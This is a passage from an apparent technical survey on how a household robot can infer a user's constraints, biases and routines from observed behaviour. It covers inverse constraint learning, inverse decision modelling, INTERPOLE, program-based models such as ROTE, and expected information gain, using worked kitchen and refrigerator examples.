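2. For each place and each action, calculate what share of trips should include it according to the model. Do the same for other features of a trip, such as passing close to the dog.
3. Cross out everything that appears in any observed trip.
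4. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
5. Recalculate the shares and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

Finding the best combination of constraints directly would take far too long in a large house. Scobee and Sastry prove that the step-by-step search rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The method needs a stopping rule because the set of constraints that fits best forbids everything the user hasn't done. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method with a penalty for the size of the set. Scobee and Sastry instead stop when a new constraint reduces the mismatch between predicted and observed trips by less than a threshold. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.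 The reduction is $-\log(1-m)$, or 0.69 for the kitchen. With their recommended threshold of 0.1, the robot will never mark a place as forbidden if fewer than about 10% of its predicted trips include it, however many trips it observes. More observations can still show that some places it marked as forbidden are allowed.

A constraint can be detected only if it stops the user from doing something they would otherwise have done. In one simulation, agents crossed a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right and were not allowed to move diagonally up and to the left. The method missed that rule because agents heading for the bottom right would not have made that move anyway.

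Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, then looked for constraints on a grid of one-foot squares. The method detected the obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these were enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three free squares.

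The method fails if the user breaks a constraint even once. If they run through the kitchen to rescue a burning pan, step 3 permanently removes the kitchen from the list. The robot could allow for emergencies by giving forbidden trips a small probability instead of zero, but then the constraint becomes harder to distinguish from a strong dislike.

### Telling a constraint from a strong dislike

Suppose the user may enter the kitchen but dislikes it by 5 units, perhaps because of the smell. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of avoiding it on one trip is $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%, and the probability of avoiding it on all ten trips is 0.94. Under a strict prohibition that probability would be 1, so the likelihood of the dislike is 0.94 times that of the prohibition.

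If the robot starts with a probability of 90% that the user has nothing against the kitchen, 5% that it is off limits and 5% that they dislike it this much, the ten trips change these to about 1%, 51% and 48%. The robot is now nearly certain that the user avoids the kitchen, but it can hardly tell whether the reason is a prohibition or dislike. Watching more trips of the same kind would be a very slow way to find out, because the user would have to avoid the kitchen about 450 times before the evidence favoured a prohibition by 20 to 1.

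A large enough temptation distinguishes a dislike of the kitchen from a rule against entering it much faster. Suppose the user knows there is a cake in the kitchen, worth 8 units to them. If they merely dislike the kitchen, they are now 3 units better off going in, so they will do so 95% of the time. If they still walk around, the probability that the kitchen is off limits rises from 51% to about 96%. If they go in, it isn't off limits. A cake worth only 3 units would help little, because a user who dislikes the kitchen would still stay out 88% of the time.

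If the reason is dislike, the user's choice to pass up even the large cake shows only that the dislike is probably stronger than 8 units. That is enough to predict ordinary errands but not to choose an explanation, since a user who merely dislikes the smell has no reason to object when the robot goes in. Tempting people is also a bad way to investigate a constraint that protects them. To find out how bad someone's knee is, a robot should ask them rather than put cake on the top shelf.

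The example was manageable because the robot knew everything else about the user's rewards. In general, many combinations of rewards and constraints can produce the same behaviour, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Researchers usually assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't. If the assumed reward is wrong, this method can easily report constraints that don't exist. For example, if a user avoids a short corridor because it's ugly, a robot that assumes the user only wants to save time could conclude that the corridor is forbidden.

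### Inferring constraints as a two-player game

Listing every possible trip is impossible when a robot arm or a car moves continuously. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between two programs instead. The learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward without breaking the current constraint $c$ more than the user does. Its opponent then looks for a constraint that the learner breaks and the user does not:

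$$\max_c \; J(\pi, c) - J(\pi^U, c)$$

$J(\pi, c)$ is how much policy $\pi$ violates the constraint on average, and $\pi^U$ is the user's policy. This general approach is called inverse constraint learning.

In the garden example, the learner starts without a constraint and goes through the kitchen on half its trips. The user never does, so the opponent forbids the kitchen. The learner then switches to the other two routes, and its behaviour matches the user's. The opponent compares the user with all the policies the learner has tried so far, because otherwise it might drop the constraint as soon as the learner started to obey it.

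Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, one of the constraints found in this way leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and is almost as safe, even if the demonstrator isn't optimal. However, the proof covers only how the learner behaves, not whether it has found the true constraint. If two constraints differ only in places the demonstrator never visits, the game can't distinguish them. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery more than is needed, which is reasonable if the robot only has to act safely. But a robot that is meant to tell the user "the kitchen floor is dry" has to know that the user was avoiding the kitchen floor.

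Observing several kinds of errand helps with this. If the robot has only watched the user walk to the garden, the opponent can forbid the bathroom, the cellar and everywhere else the user had no reason to go. Once the robot has also seen the user fetch towels and wine, the bathroom and cellar are clearly allowed. A place the user avoids even when the quickest route goes through it is then much more likely to be off limits.

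Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through walls but incurred a penalty for doing so, and the method had to infer the walls' locations from demonstrations of ten tasks. When it learned from one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work either, but learning a single constraint from all ten tasks together recovered nearly the whole maze.

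To guarantee exact recovery, the robot would need far more variety. In a house with 100 locations and four actions in each, the proof requires 400 different optimal policies, none of which is a mixture of the others. Fewer tasks are enough if the robot only needs to do well on average on errands like those it has already seen.

### Constraints that depend on what a person can do

A constraint inferred from behaviour may also cover more than what the person is trying to avoid. Suppose a user pushes a heavy trolley that takes two metres to stop from full speed, and is careful not to hit a glass door. They will never be moving towards the door at full speed when it is less than two metres away, because they couldn't stop in time. A robot that watches them will learn to treat all those situations as forbidden, although the only failure is hitting the door.

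Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that under ideal conditions inverse constraint learning finds the set of situations from which the demonstrator can no longer avoid failure. This set is the "backward reachable tube" of the title. Somebody who successfully avoids the door never enters any of these situations, so they behave the same whether their rule is "don't hit the door" or "don't get into a position where you will", and observing more of their successful behaviour can't show which rule they follow.

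Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, each driving around a round obstacle on about 200 tasks. In both cases the learned constraint resembled the backward reachable tube, and it was larger for the less agile car. A less agile car can safely start from a more agile car's constraint, because it can add its own stopping distance. But a less agile car's constraint is too cautious for a more agile car, and may even rule out every way of doing the task.

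The robot should use the larger constraint to predict the user, since it describes where they won't go, but not to plan its own movements. If the robot surprises the user by driving quickly up to the door, it should explain the difference between the two constraints by saying that it can stop in time.

For future work, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only what they all avoid. A household robot could do a rough version of this by watching the rest of the family. If the user never takes the cellar stairs but a teenage son does, the stairs are probably not off limits to everyone. They could still be off limits to the user for a reason other than ability, such as a doctor's advice.

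### Learning without unsafe examples

Many methods for learning constraints need the learner to try things out, or need recordings of somebody breaking the constraint. Neither is acceptable when the constraint protects a person. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations and let the program imagine the alternatives:

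1. From the demonstrations, the program learns to predict where actions lead.
2. It takes a short piece of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly and predicts what would have happened.
3. It keeps the changes that would have earned more reward, including an estimate of the reward still to come.
4. It trains a neural network to mark those imagined movements as forbidden and the demonstrated ones as allowed.

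The reasoning behind step 3 is that an optimal demonstrator would have taken any better alternative that was allowed. The network must also satisfy an approximate version of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe how a problem's constraints limit its best solution.

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas the program found overlapped with the true ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The main earlier method, which also learned from possibly unsafe behaviour, scored 0.425. In five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the program's constraints had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with the earlier method's, but they earned less reward in three of the tasks.

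These are good results for a robot that learns from experts, but the assumption of optimality is a serious problem with ordinary users. A user who stops planning too soon also passes up a better alternative, and Zhang and colleagues' method would count this as evidence that the pantry is forbidden. Before a robot applies a method like this to a person, it should rule out limited planning depth and attention as explanations for the person's behaviour.

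### Several people with different preferences

People in the same house may share constraints but want different things. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) estimate both the shared constraints and the different preferences from a mixed set of trips, with no record of who made which. Their program estimates how probable it is that each trip came from each type of person, then adjusts each type's preferences to fit its trips. It then adds the constraints that most improve the fit for everybody, and repeats these steps.

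They tested it on 20 trips by two simulated walkers, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, on a five-by-five grid with water that neither could cross. The mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

Separating the two types of walker contributed very little to the improvement over the older methods. When Shah and colleagues made the program assume that everybody had the same preferences, it scored 0.891 out of 1 for finding the forbidden squares, compared with 0.907 for the full version. Both scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs. The improvement probably comes more from learning the preferences at all, since the older methods take the reward as given.

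The program also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither walker had visited them. Shah and colleagues warn that a badly chosen threshold can make it do the same to squares that people merely dislike. A further difficulty for user models is that the program considers only places that nobody has visited, so it can find a rule that applies to the whole house but not that one person can't climb the stairs. To find that, the robot has to analyse each person's trips separately.

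*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects more broadly to separating tasks from safety in advance. When people say which of two behaviours they prefer, their answers reflect an unknown mixture of objectives, which the paper treats as the more realistic case.

### Demonstrators limited by their controls

Sometimes the equipment limits what the user can do. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, so the arm goes sideways, then forwards, then down, though they would presumably be happy for it to go straight to the object.

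*When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents LfCD-GRIP, a method for learning from such demonstrations. The robot ignores the person's actions and learns how close each state is to the goal. A state $k$ steps from the end of a demonstration gets the value $\delta^k$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the robot earns reward for moving to states with higher values.

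This alone would discourage shortcuts, because the robot has no reliable values for places the person never went. LfCD-GRIP estimates these values from the robot's own attempts. Suppose the robot leaves a state it confidently estimates is 10 steps from the goal and, four moves later, reaches one it confidently estimates is 2 steps away. It then treats the state halfway between them as 6 steps away. To measure its confidence, the robot repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and checks how much the results vary.

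On a real robot arm, the resulting policy picked up an object in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds. In a simulated grid where the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, LfCD-GRIP was the only method tested that found the diagonal shortcut. LfCD-GRIP needs a task with a clear goal state, so it would not suit tasks like keeping a room tidy.

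LfCD-GRIP doesn't estimate the constraint, but its results matter for user models because what a person does with the joystick is a poor guide to what they expect the robot to do by itself. If the robot knows the constraint, as it would with its own joystick, it can include the constraint in $\tau$ when it interprets the person's actions and leave it out when it estimates the expected policy.

### How to use these methods with real users

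Very little of this research has involved people. Scobee and Sastry's 16 volunteers avoided a visible obstacle, and Li and colleagues collected joystick demonstrations for the arm but used artificially restricted experts in their other tests. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) mentions observed human movement as an application but tests its method on a pendulum. Kim, Qadri, Zhang, Shah and their colleagues all used simulated demonstrators in their experiments. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) also uses simulated demonstrators, and applies the learned constraints to correct a robot's unsafe commands in four simulated systems.

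Simulated demonstrators follow their constraints perfectly and have rewards that the researchers chose, whereas real users make exceptions, act out of habit and may be wrong about what is forbidden. A user model has to correctly identify what a person believes they can't do, but neither the obstacle experiment nor the joystick experiment compared an inferred constraint with such a belief.

For now, a household robot would do better to start with a short list of plausible constraints, such as wet floors, locked doors, stairs and heavy objects, than to search every square of the house. It should include a dislike and a false belief as alternatives and look for evidence that separates them:

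| Why the user stays out of the kitchen | What would show it | What to say when the robot goes in |
|---|---|---|
| They think the floor is wet | they go in once they hear that it is dry | "The floor is dry" |
| They cannot manage the step | they say so, and others go in | "I can manage the step", unless they already expect this |
| They dislike the smell | they go in for something they want enough | usually nothing |
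| They have had no reason to go in | they go in on a different errand | nothing |

Asking the user will often be quicker than waiting for this evidence, which matters most if the user could get hurt. The robot should also keep its own safety rules separate from its estimate of the user's. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, train agents to act safely without working out what the constraint is, which may be enough for the robot's own movements. But the robot then can't cite the constraint when a user asks why it went through the kitchen.

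## Writing the user's policy in a form people can read

A robot can have good estimates of a user's beliefs, planning limits and constraints and still store the resulting policy in a form nobody can check, such as a neural network or a long table of probabilities. A readable version for the cold drink might look like this:

```
when the user wants a cold drink:
    go to the refrigerator
    if it holds a cold can, take it
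    otherwise go to the pantry, pour a drink and add ice
```

The robot can compare this policy with its own and look for the line where they differ. The robot goes straight to the last line because it already knows that the refrigerator is empty. The difference is therefore in the condition on the third line, and the useful explanation is that there is no cold can.

The user can also correct a readable policy. If they would rather drink tap water than bother with ice, they can say so, and the robot changes one line. An auditor could notice that the robot has wrongly concluded the user will never reach the pantry. But Sakai and Nagai argue that people can't directly observe their own policies either, so the robot should treat a user's correction as strong evidence and keep checking it against what the user does.

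A readable policy can summarise a user's behaviour accurately without describing how the user thinks, since habit and careful planning could both produce the four lines above. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) raises the same problem for computer-generated models of cognition, since an automated search can find different programs that behave identically.

### Describing how a person falls short of an ideal

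One way to make a policy readable is to describe it with a few meaningful numbers. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, set out a general method for this. Their forward problem starts from a situation and a set of parameters, such as a person's goals, knowledge and biases, and works out how that person would behave. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour. The investigator fixes some of the parameters, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, and infers the rest, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$:

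$$G : (\text{behaviour},\ \theta_{\text{norm}}) \rightarrow \theta_{\text{desc}}$$

Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers the reward and assumes that the person pursues it well. Here the investigator can fix the reward and ask how the person falls short in pursuing it. Feeding the inferred parameters back into the forward problem gives the best imitation of the person that those parameters allow. Jarrett and colleagues call this an "as-if" interpretation and say that it is not a scientific account of what happens in anyone's head.

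The worked example uses three numbers. One is flexibility, which is how far a person will depart from a default habit to get a better outcome. If the default gives every action the same probability, the person's choices follow the softmax rule, and flexibility is its $\beta$.

Optimism is how far a person's beliefs lean towards what they would like to be true. Suppose a user doesn't know whether a can takes five minutes or twenty to cool in the freezer, and even odds would be a fair judgement. If fast cooling is worth 2 units more to them than slow cooling, an optimism of 1 multiplies the odds of fast cooling by $e^2$, so they act as though its probability were 88%. An optimism of 0 leaves the probability at 50%, and an optimism of −1, which is pessimism, lowers it to 12%. The even odds represent the user's imperfect knowledge of freezers, and optimism is a separate bias that shifts those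 odds.

The last number, adaptivity, describes how the person handles surprise when evidence changes their beliefs.

Jarrett and colleagues first tried this on simulated doctors, who could keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test was right 70% of the time. Doctors lost 1 point per test, gained 10 for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. For a doctor who knows the test's accuracy, two positive results raise the probability of disease from 50% to 84%, and a third raises it to 93%. The unbiased doctor waited for three positive results. An overly optimistic doctor stopped after two because they read too much into the results. A doctor with low adaptivity read the results correctly but also stopped after two, because they were content with less evidence.

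The method could tell these two doctors apart, but inverse reinforcement learning could not, because it assumed that both were perfectly rational. It underestimated how much they cared about mistakes, inferring penalty-to-reward ratios of 2.7 and 2.6 when the true ratio was 3.6. Anyone trying to help these doctors would need to know the difference, since only the optimist has something to learn about the test.

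Jarrett and colleagues then turned to real records of 1,737 patients from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of dementia. Clinicians saw the patients every six months and decided each time whether to order an MRI scan. The researchers set the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. They report the inverse of optimism, so a higher number means a more neutral clinician:

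| Patients | Inverse of optimism | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.26 |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.0017 |
| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 |

The researchers conclude that clinicians are less optimistic about patients in groups with a higher risk of dementia. The contrast with the overall figure may be real, but the differences between the three groups mean very little, because optimism values of 0.0017 and 0.0004 are both practically zero. The result also depends on the rewards the researchers chose. If clinicians valued certainty more than the researchers assumed, their extra scans might look like the result of a bias they didn't have.

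### Describing how evidence leads to actions

Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, leave out the reward altogether. Their method, INTERPOLE, describes a decision-maker by how their beliefs move with evidence and by where the boundaries between their actions lie. After taking action $a_t$ and observing $z_t$, the person updates the probability they give to each state:

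$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \sum_s b_t(s)\,T(s' \mid s, a_t)\,O(z_t \mid a_t, s')$$

$T$ stands for how the person thinks the situation changes, and $O$ for how likely they think each observation is. Neither has to be accurate. The person then chooses an action according to

$$\pi(a \mid b) \propto e^{-\eta \lVert b - \mu_a \rVert^2}.$$

Each action has a typical belief $\mu_a$, and the person tends to take the action whose typical belief is closest to their current belief. A higher $\eta$ makes the choice more predictable.

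Suppose users who go to the refrigerator are typically 90% confident that it holds a cold can, and users who go to the pantry are typically 30% confident. The boundary between the two choices is halfway, at 60%. With $\eta = 10$, a user who is 80% confident goes to the refrigerator 99% of the time. Then they notice an empty can in the sink, which they consider three times as likely if the last cold can is gone. Their odds that the refrigerator holds a cold can fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57% confidence, and they now choose the pantry about two times in three. A robot can use this model to predict that pointing to the sink may be enough to change the user's plan.

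A program fits the model by alternating between estimating the hidden states behind each record and adjusting the beliefs and boundaries to make the records more probable. The investigator has to supply the list of states.

Hüyük and colleagues tested whether INTERPOLE could recover a mistaken belief. They simulated a doctor who thought a test missed 20% of ill patients, when it really missed 40%. The test came back negative for 60% of healthy patients. The doctor therefore believed that each negative result multiplied the odds of health by $0.6/0.2 = 3$. Starting from even odds, two negative results gave odds of 9:1, or 90%, and the doctor declared the patient healthy. Someone who knew the real miss rate would have been only 69% sure. INTERPOLE correctly placed the doctor's threshold for declaring a patient healthy at about 90%. A method that assumed accurate beliefs placed it at about 70%,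 which wrongly suggested that the doctor was careless rather than misinformed.

The researchers had to tell INTERPOLE what the doctor believed at the start, because they found that otherwise a wrong starting belief and a wrong belief about the test could compensate for each other.

They also applied the method to the Alzheimer's records, using three states: normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. After leaving out irregular visits, they had 1,626 patients, most with three visits in a row. INTERPOLE draws the clinician's estimated belief about each patient over time as a path across a triangle with one state at each corner. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the typical policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit made impairment almost certain, which the clinician could have known 12 months earlier. About 6.5% of patients had a similar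 history. The researchers also estimated that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, because no result would have changed the estimated belief much.

Nine clinicians from four countries looked at the results. All nine preferred the path of beliefs to a plain list of one patient's tests and results, and seven preferred the boundaries to a reward function as a description of the policy. These preferences are encouraging, but they don't show that the clinicians could predict decisions from the descriptions or spot errors in them.

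The model's predictions were also weak. Given one visit with a scan and one without, INTERPOLE would assign the higher probability of a scan to the correct visit 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained only to imitate the clinicians reached 61%. Making the policy readable therefore reduced accuracy very little, but neither model did much better than guessing. An apparently late diagnosis is a good reason to reread a patient's file, but it doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Hüyük and colleagues say that INTERPOLE describes how a person effectively behaves and does not identify their real intentions.

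### Writing a routine as a program

A lot of everyday behaviour needs no such analysis. People wait for the green light and then cross, and a driver can predict this without knowing where they are going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use this idea in a system called ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), which describes a person's behaviour with short computer programs:

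1. A language model receives a record of what the person saw and did, and writes 30 Python programs that might have produced it. Its instructions are to keep the programs short and to assume that the person switches between a few modes by fixed rules.
2. Each program starts with a weight equal to the probability the language model gave to its text. Every extra piece of code lowers that probability, so shorter programs tend to start ahead.
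3. ROTE runs each program on the recorded situations. The action a program predicts gets a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share the error rate $\varepsilon$ equally.
4. Bayes' rule multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to what the person really did. If a program gets every step wrong, the language model writes a replacement.
5. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and lets them vote in proportion to their weights.

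Suppose the user has five possible actions: going to the refrigerator, the pantry, the sink or the table, or staying put. With an error rate of 0.1, a program assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and $0.1/4 = 0.025$ to each of the others. Program A predicts that the user always goes to the refrigerator for a drink. Program B predicts that they go there in the morning and to the pantry after lunch. The robot starts with odds of 1:1 between the two programs.

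Morning trips to the refrigerator leave the odds unchanged, because both programs predict them equally well. One afternoon the user goes to the pantry. Program B gave this a probability of 0.9 and program A gave it 0.025, so the odds move to 36:1 in favour of B, a 97% probability for B. A second afternoon trip raises them to 1,296:1. Even if B had started a thousand times less probable than A because of its extra condition, those two trips would have put it ahead.

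The result depends on the error rate, much as inverse planning depends on $\beta$. With an error rate of 0.3, a single trip moves the odds only to about 9:1. ROTE also treats errors more crudely than the softmax rule does, assigning the same probability to every unpredicted action, whether the user takes a slightly slower route or walks into the garden.

### How well the programs predict

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents move around walls and carry coloured blocks. They wrote ten agents by hand. Some followed simple patterns, such as patrolling the walls clockwise, and others planned a route, for example to take a green block to a corner. ROTE used 20 observed steps to predict the next ten.

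In one test, ten participants acted out the same ten behaviours without seeing the code. Another test used Partnr, a simulator in which language-model agents do household chores such as clearing up toys. ROTE had to predict which of 19 types of action the agents would take next.

The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly for the best version of each method. In every test, Jha and colleagues found that a neural network trained to copy the agents also did significantly worse than ROTE.

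| Test | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written agents, next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% | 17% |
| Human players, next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Household simulator, next action | 54% | 33% | 5% | 5% |

ROTE clearly did best, but the comparison is weak evidence about inverse planning in general. AutoToM, which combines a language model with Bayesian inverse planning, was no better than guessing in two of the tests. With two of the three language models it scored exactly zero, which suggests it wasn't running properly. All three models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, whereas AutoToM's own tests used GPT-4o.

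The human test also gave ROTE an advantage, because the participants were acting out routines that the researchers had designed as short programs. People fetching their own drinks may be less regular. Even with this advantage, ROTE predicted only a third of the participants' actions correctly over ten steps.

On average, ROTE predicted the players' next five actions about as well as twenty-five other people did. Their strengths differed on two kinds of behaviour that a household robot will often encounter. ROTE was better at predicting repetitive patterns, such as moving up where possible and otherwise down, while people were better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

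ROTE also used an agent's behaviour on one grid to predict the agent's next ten actions on a different grid, without changing the programs or their weights. These predictions were less accurate than those on the original grid but still more accurate than the other methods' predictions. Writing the programs takes a while, but running them is quick, so ROTE is much faster than the other language-model methods when a robot needs many predictions.

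Several things made it worse:

- **A language model that was poor at code.** On the hand-written agents, ROTE's best score fell from 52% to 31% when a general model of the same size replaced one specialised in programming. In the household simulator it fell to 11%, well below the 33% that the general model achieved when asked directly.
- **Summarising too early.** ROTE can first describe the behaviour in words and then write programs from the description. This helped slightly with the hand-written agents, but in the household simulator it cut accuracy from 54% to 16%, probably because the summary left out details that mattered.
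- **Forcing behaviour into fixed modes.** Strict rules about the form of the program did little harm with the hand-written agents. In the household simulator, where agents had goals and couldn't see everything, they lowered accuracy from 54% to 44%.

The programs can also be readable without being informative. In one published example from the grid, the program picks a possible move at random. Another, from the household simulator, explores the first room on its list whenever exploring is an option. It contains no reference to the chore, so reading it would not tell a user why the agent was in the kitchen.

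### Finding the line where two programs differ

Readable programs are most useful to a robot that has to explain itself if the robot can compare the user's program with its own. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for rock-paper-scissors. The researchers used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds against a computer opponent with predictable habits, and had several language models play the same opponents. They then searched for readable programs that predicted each player well, using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly revise programs and keeps the better ones. They chose the simplest candidate that predicted almost as well as the best.

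The programs for people and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned which moves had worked and predicted the opponent's next move. But the human program only counted how often the opponent had played rock, paper or scissors, whereas Gemini's counted how often each move followed another. This could explain why Gemini won more often against opponents with more complicated habits. The human program predicted people's moves about as well as a neural network did, but Wang and colleagues still treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. The human program also describes an average player, based on nearly 130,000 choices, while a robot has to understand one person from far fewer.

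A robot could save effort by starting from a program it already has. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) does this for wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which people work out a rule from example grids of coloured squares. A language model receives the correct program and makes a limited set of edits until the program produces the person's wrong answer. The edits are a guess at where the person's rule differed from the correct one. The researchers kept 8,246 distinct programs that passed their checks, from 93,855 attempts at explaining human errors. In the kitchen, the robot could edit its own policy until the policy led to the refrigerator, and the smallest edit would be to the line about the cold can.

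Such searches need constraints, because a program can fit a person's behaviour well and still make no sense as a description of that person. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, add one check that rejects models with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters. For example, thirst and patience are redundant in a program that sends the user to the pantry whenever thirst times patience exceeds 6, because only the product affects behaviour. The robot could report a thirsty, impatient user or a patient one who is hardly thirsty, and the data would support both equally. In three behavioural tasks, the models that passed these checks predicted about as well as models designed for each task.

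### Choosing a form for a household robot

| Form | Data needed | Transfer to new situations | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few numbers for biases (inverse decision modelling) | 1,000 simulated cases in the test, plus states and rewards written by hand | possible in principle, if the person has the same biases there | any habit or limit that has no number of its own |
| Beliefs and boundaries (INTERPOLE) | records of 1,626 patients, plus a list of states | only where the states and actions are the same | goals and costs, and so the reason a boundary lies where it does |
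| Programs (ROTE) | 20 steps of one agent's behaviour, plus a language model that is good at code | worked on new grids, with some loss of accuracy | beliefs and goals, unless a line of code happens to express them |

Only ROTE learns from as little behaviour as a household robot might see in a day, so it is the natural choice for predicting routines. Jha and colleagues argue that if a belief is just a disposition to act, estimating a person's internal modes and the rules for switching between them is functionally equivalent to estimating their beliefs. They add that nobody has yet tested whether the structure of these programs matches how people reason about one another's minds.

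The equivalence isn't enough for explanation, because a script learned from past trips may contain no condition that would change with what the robot tells the user. Without such a condition, a robot that has just told the user the refrigerator is empty would still predict that they will walk to it. One remedy would be to write the belief into the program, as in "if the user believes there is a cold can, go to the refrigerator", and to estimate the belief separately by inverse planning. The user could then correct either the program or the estimated belief.

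## Choosing tasks and questions that reveal the most

A user's ordinary routine may never include an errand that would distinguish between two models of that user. The robot can instead work out which task or question is likely to be most informative, then set that task, ask that question, or at least watch closely when the right situation comes up.

### Measuring what an observation will tell

The standard measure is expected information gain, the amount by which an observation should reduce the robot's uncertainty on average:

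$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[H(\theta \mid D, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is what the robot is trying to estimate, $\xi$ is the task and $D$ is the behaviour it might observe. $H$ is entropy, which in bits is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is 1 bit when there are two equally likely answers and 0 when the answer is certain.

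In the faulty refrigerator example, a lukewarm can is one step away and an iced drink is in the pantry. The robot assigns equal probability to the user planning two steps ahead and four. If somebody has left the drink poured, it is only two steps away and both kinds of user go to the pantry, so the user's choice provides 0 bits of information about how far ahead they plan. If getting the drink takes all four steps, the four-step planner goes to the pantry and the two-step planner takes the can, so the choice provides 1 bit.

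People also make mistakes. Suppose that either user picks the wrong option 10% of the time. After one trip in the second layout, the robot is 90% sure of the answer, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, a gain of 0.53 bits. Repeating the trip adds only 0.21 bits on average.

The calculation depends on the list of hypotheses. Suppose the list also includes the impatient user from the earlier example, who would also take the can. If all three hypotheses are equally likely and there are no random errors, the trip yields 0.92 bits. Raising the value of the iced drink from 6 to 20 sends the impatient user to the pantry, and this different trip also yields 0.92 bits. The two trips together identify the user with certainty, whereas repeating either one adds no information.

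### Watching the search as well as the choice

A choice between two places gives the robot at most one bit of information, but the robot can learn more if it can see the search that led to the choice. Psychologists make this search visible with Mouselab, a computer task that hides the information people need and records which items they uncover. As *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* explains, the original version showed people a table of gambles with covered entries. It was unsuitable for studying planning because choosing one gamble had no effect on later ones.

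Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, describe a version for planning. The player moves a spider from the centre of a web along one of six paths, each three steps long. Each location on a path holds a gain or loss of up to \$48, and the player can pay \$1 to click on a location and see its value. Someone who clicks only on the locations next to the spider is probably planning one step ahead, while someone who clicks on the ends of the paths first is working from the possible outcomes.

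Jain and colleagues' program compares a player's clicks with 79 planning strategies and uses Bayes' rule to find the likeliest. On 2,500 simulated players, it identified the right strategy in 80% of rounds and the right broad type, out of 13, in 92%. Nobody knows a real person's true strategy, so the researchers tested whether the program could detect the effect of training on 164 people. By the program's estimates, players who received feedback on their clicks used the best strategy 58% of the time, compared with 31% for players without feedback.

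The results also cast doubt on planning depth as a description of the user. In a web where the last locations varied most in value, the most common strategy after practice was to inspect the ends of the paths until a click revealed the best possible outcome (45% of rounds). Such a player looks three steps ahead but may never check the first two steps. A robot that models this user as a three-step planner could wrongly assume that they have considered those steps and don't need them explained.

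The extra effort of uncovering information with a mouse can change how people process it and make decisions. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* raises this objection even to designs where people only move the mouse over a box without clicking, and uses eye tracking instead. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* has people move the mouse over boxes and treats the resulting data as comparable to eye tracking. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) uses a similar method in mazes, hiding each obstacle until the participant's mouse passes over it. The theory that people plan with a simplified picture of the scene predicted which obstacles participants uncovered and for how long, consistent with earlier memory tests.

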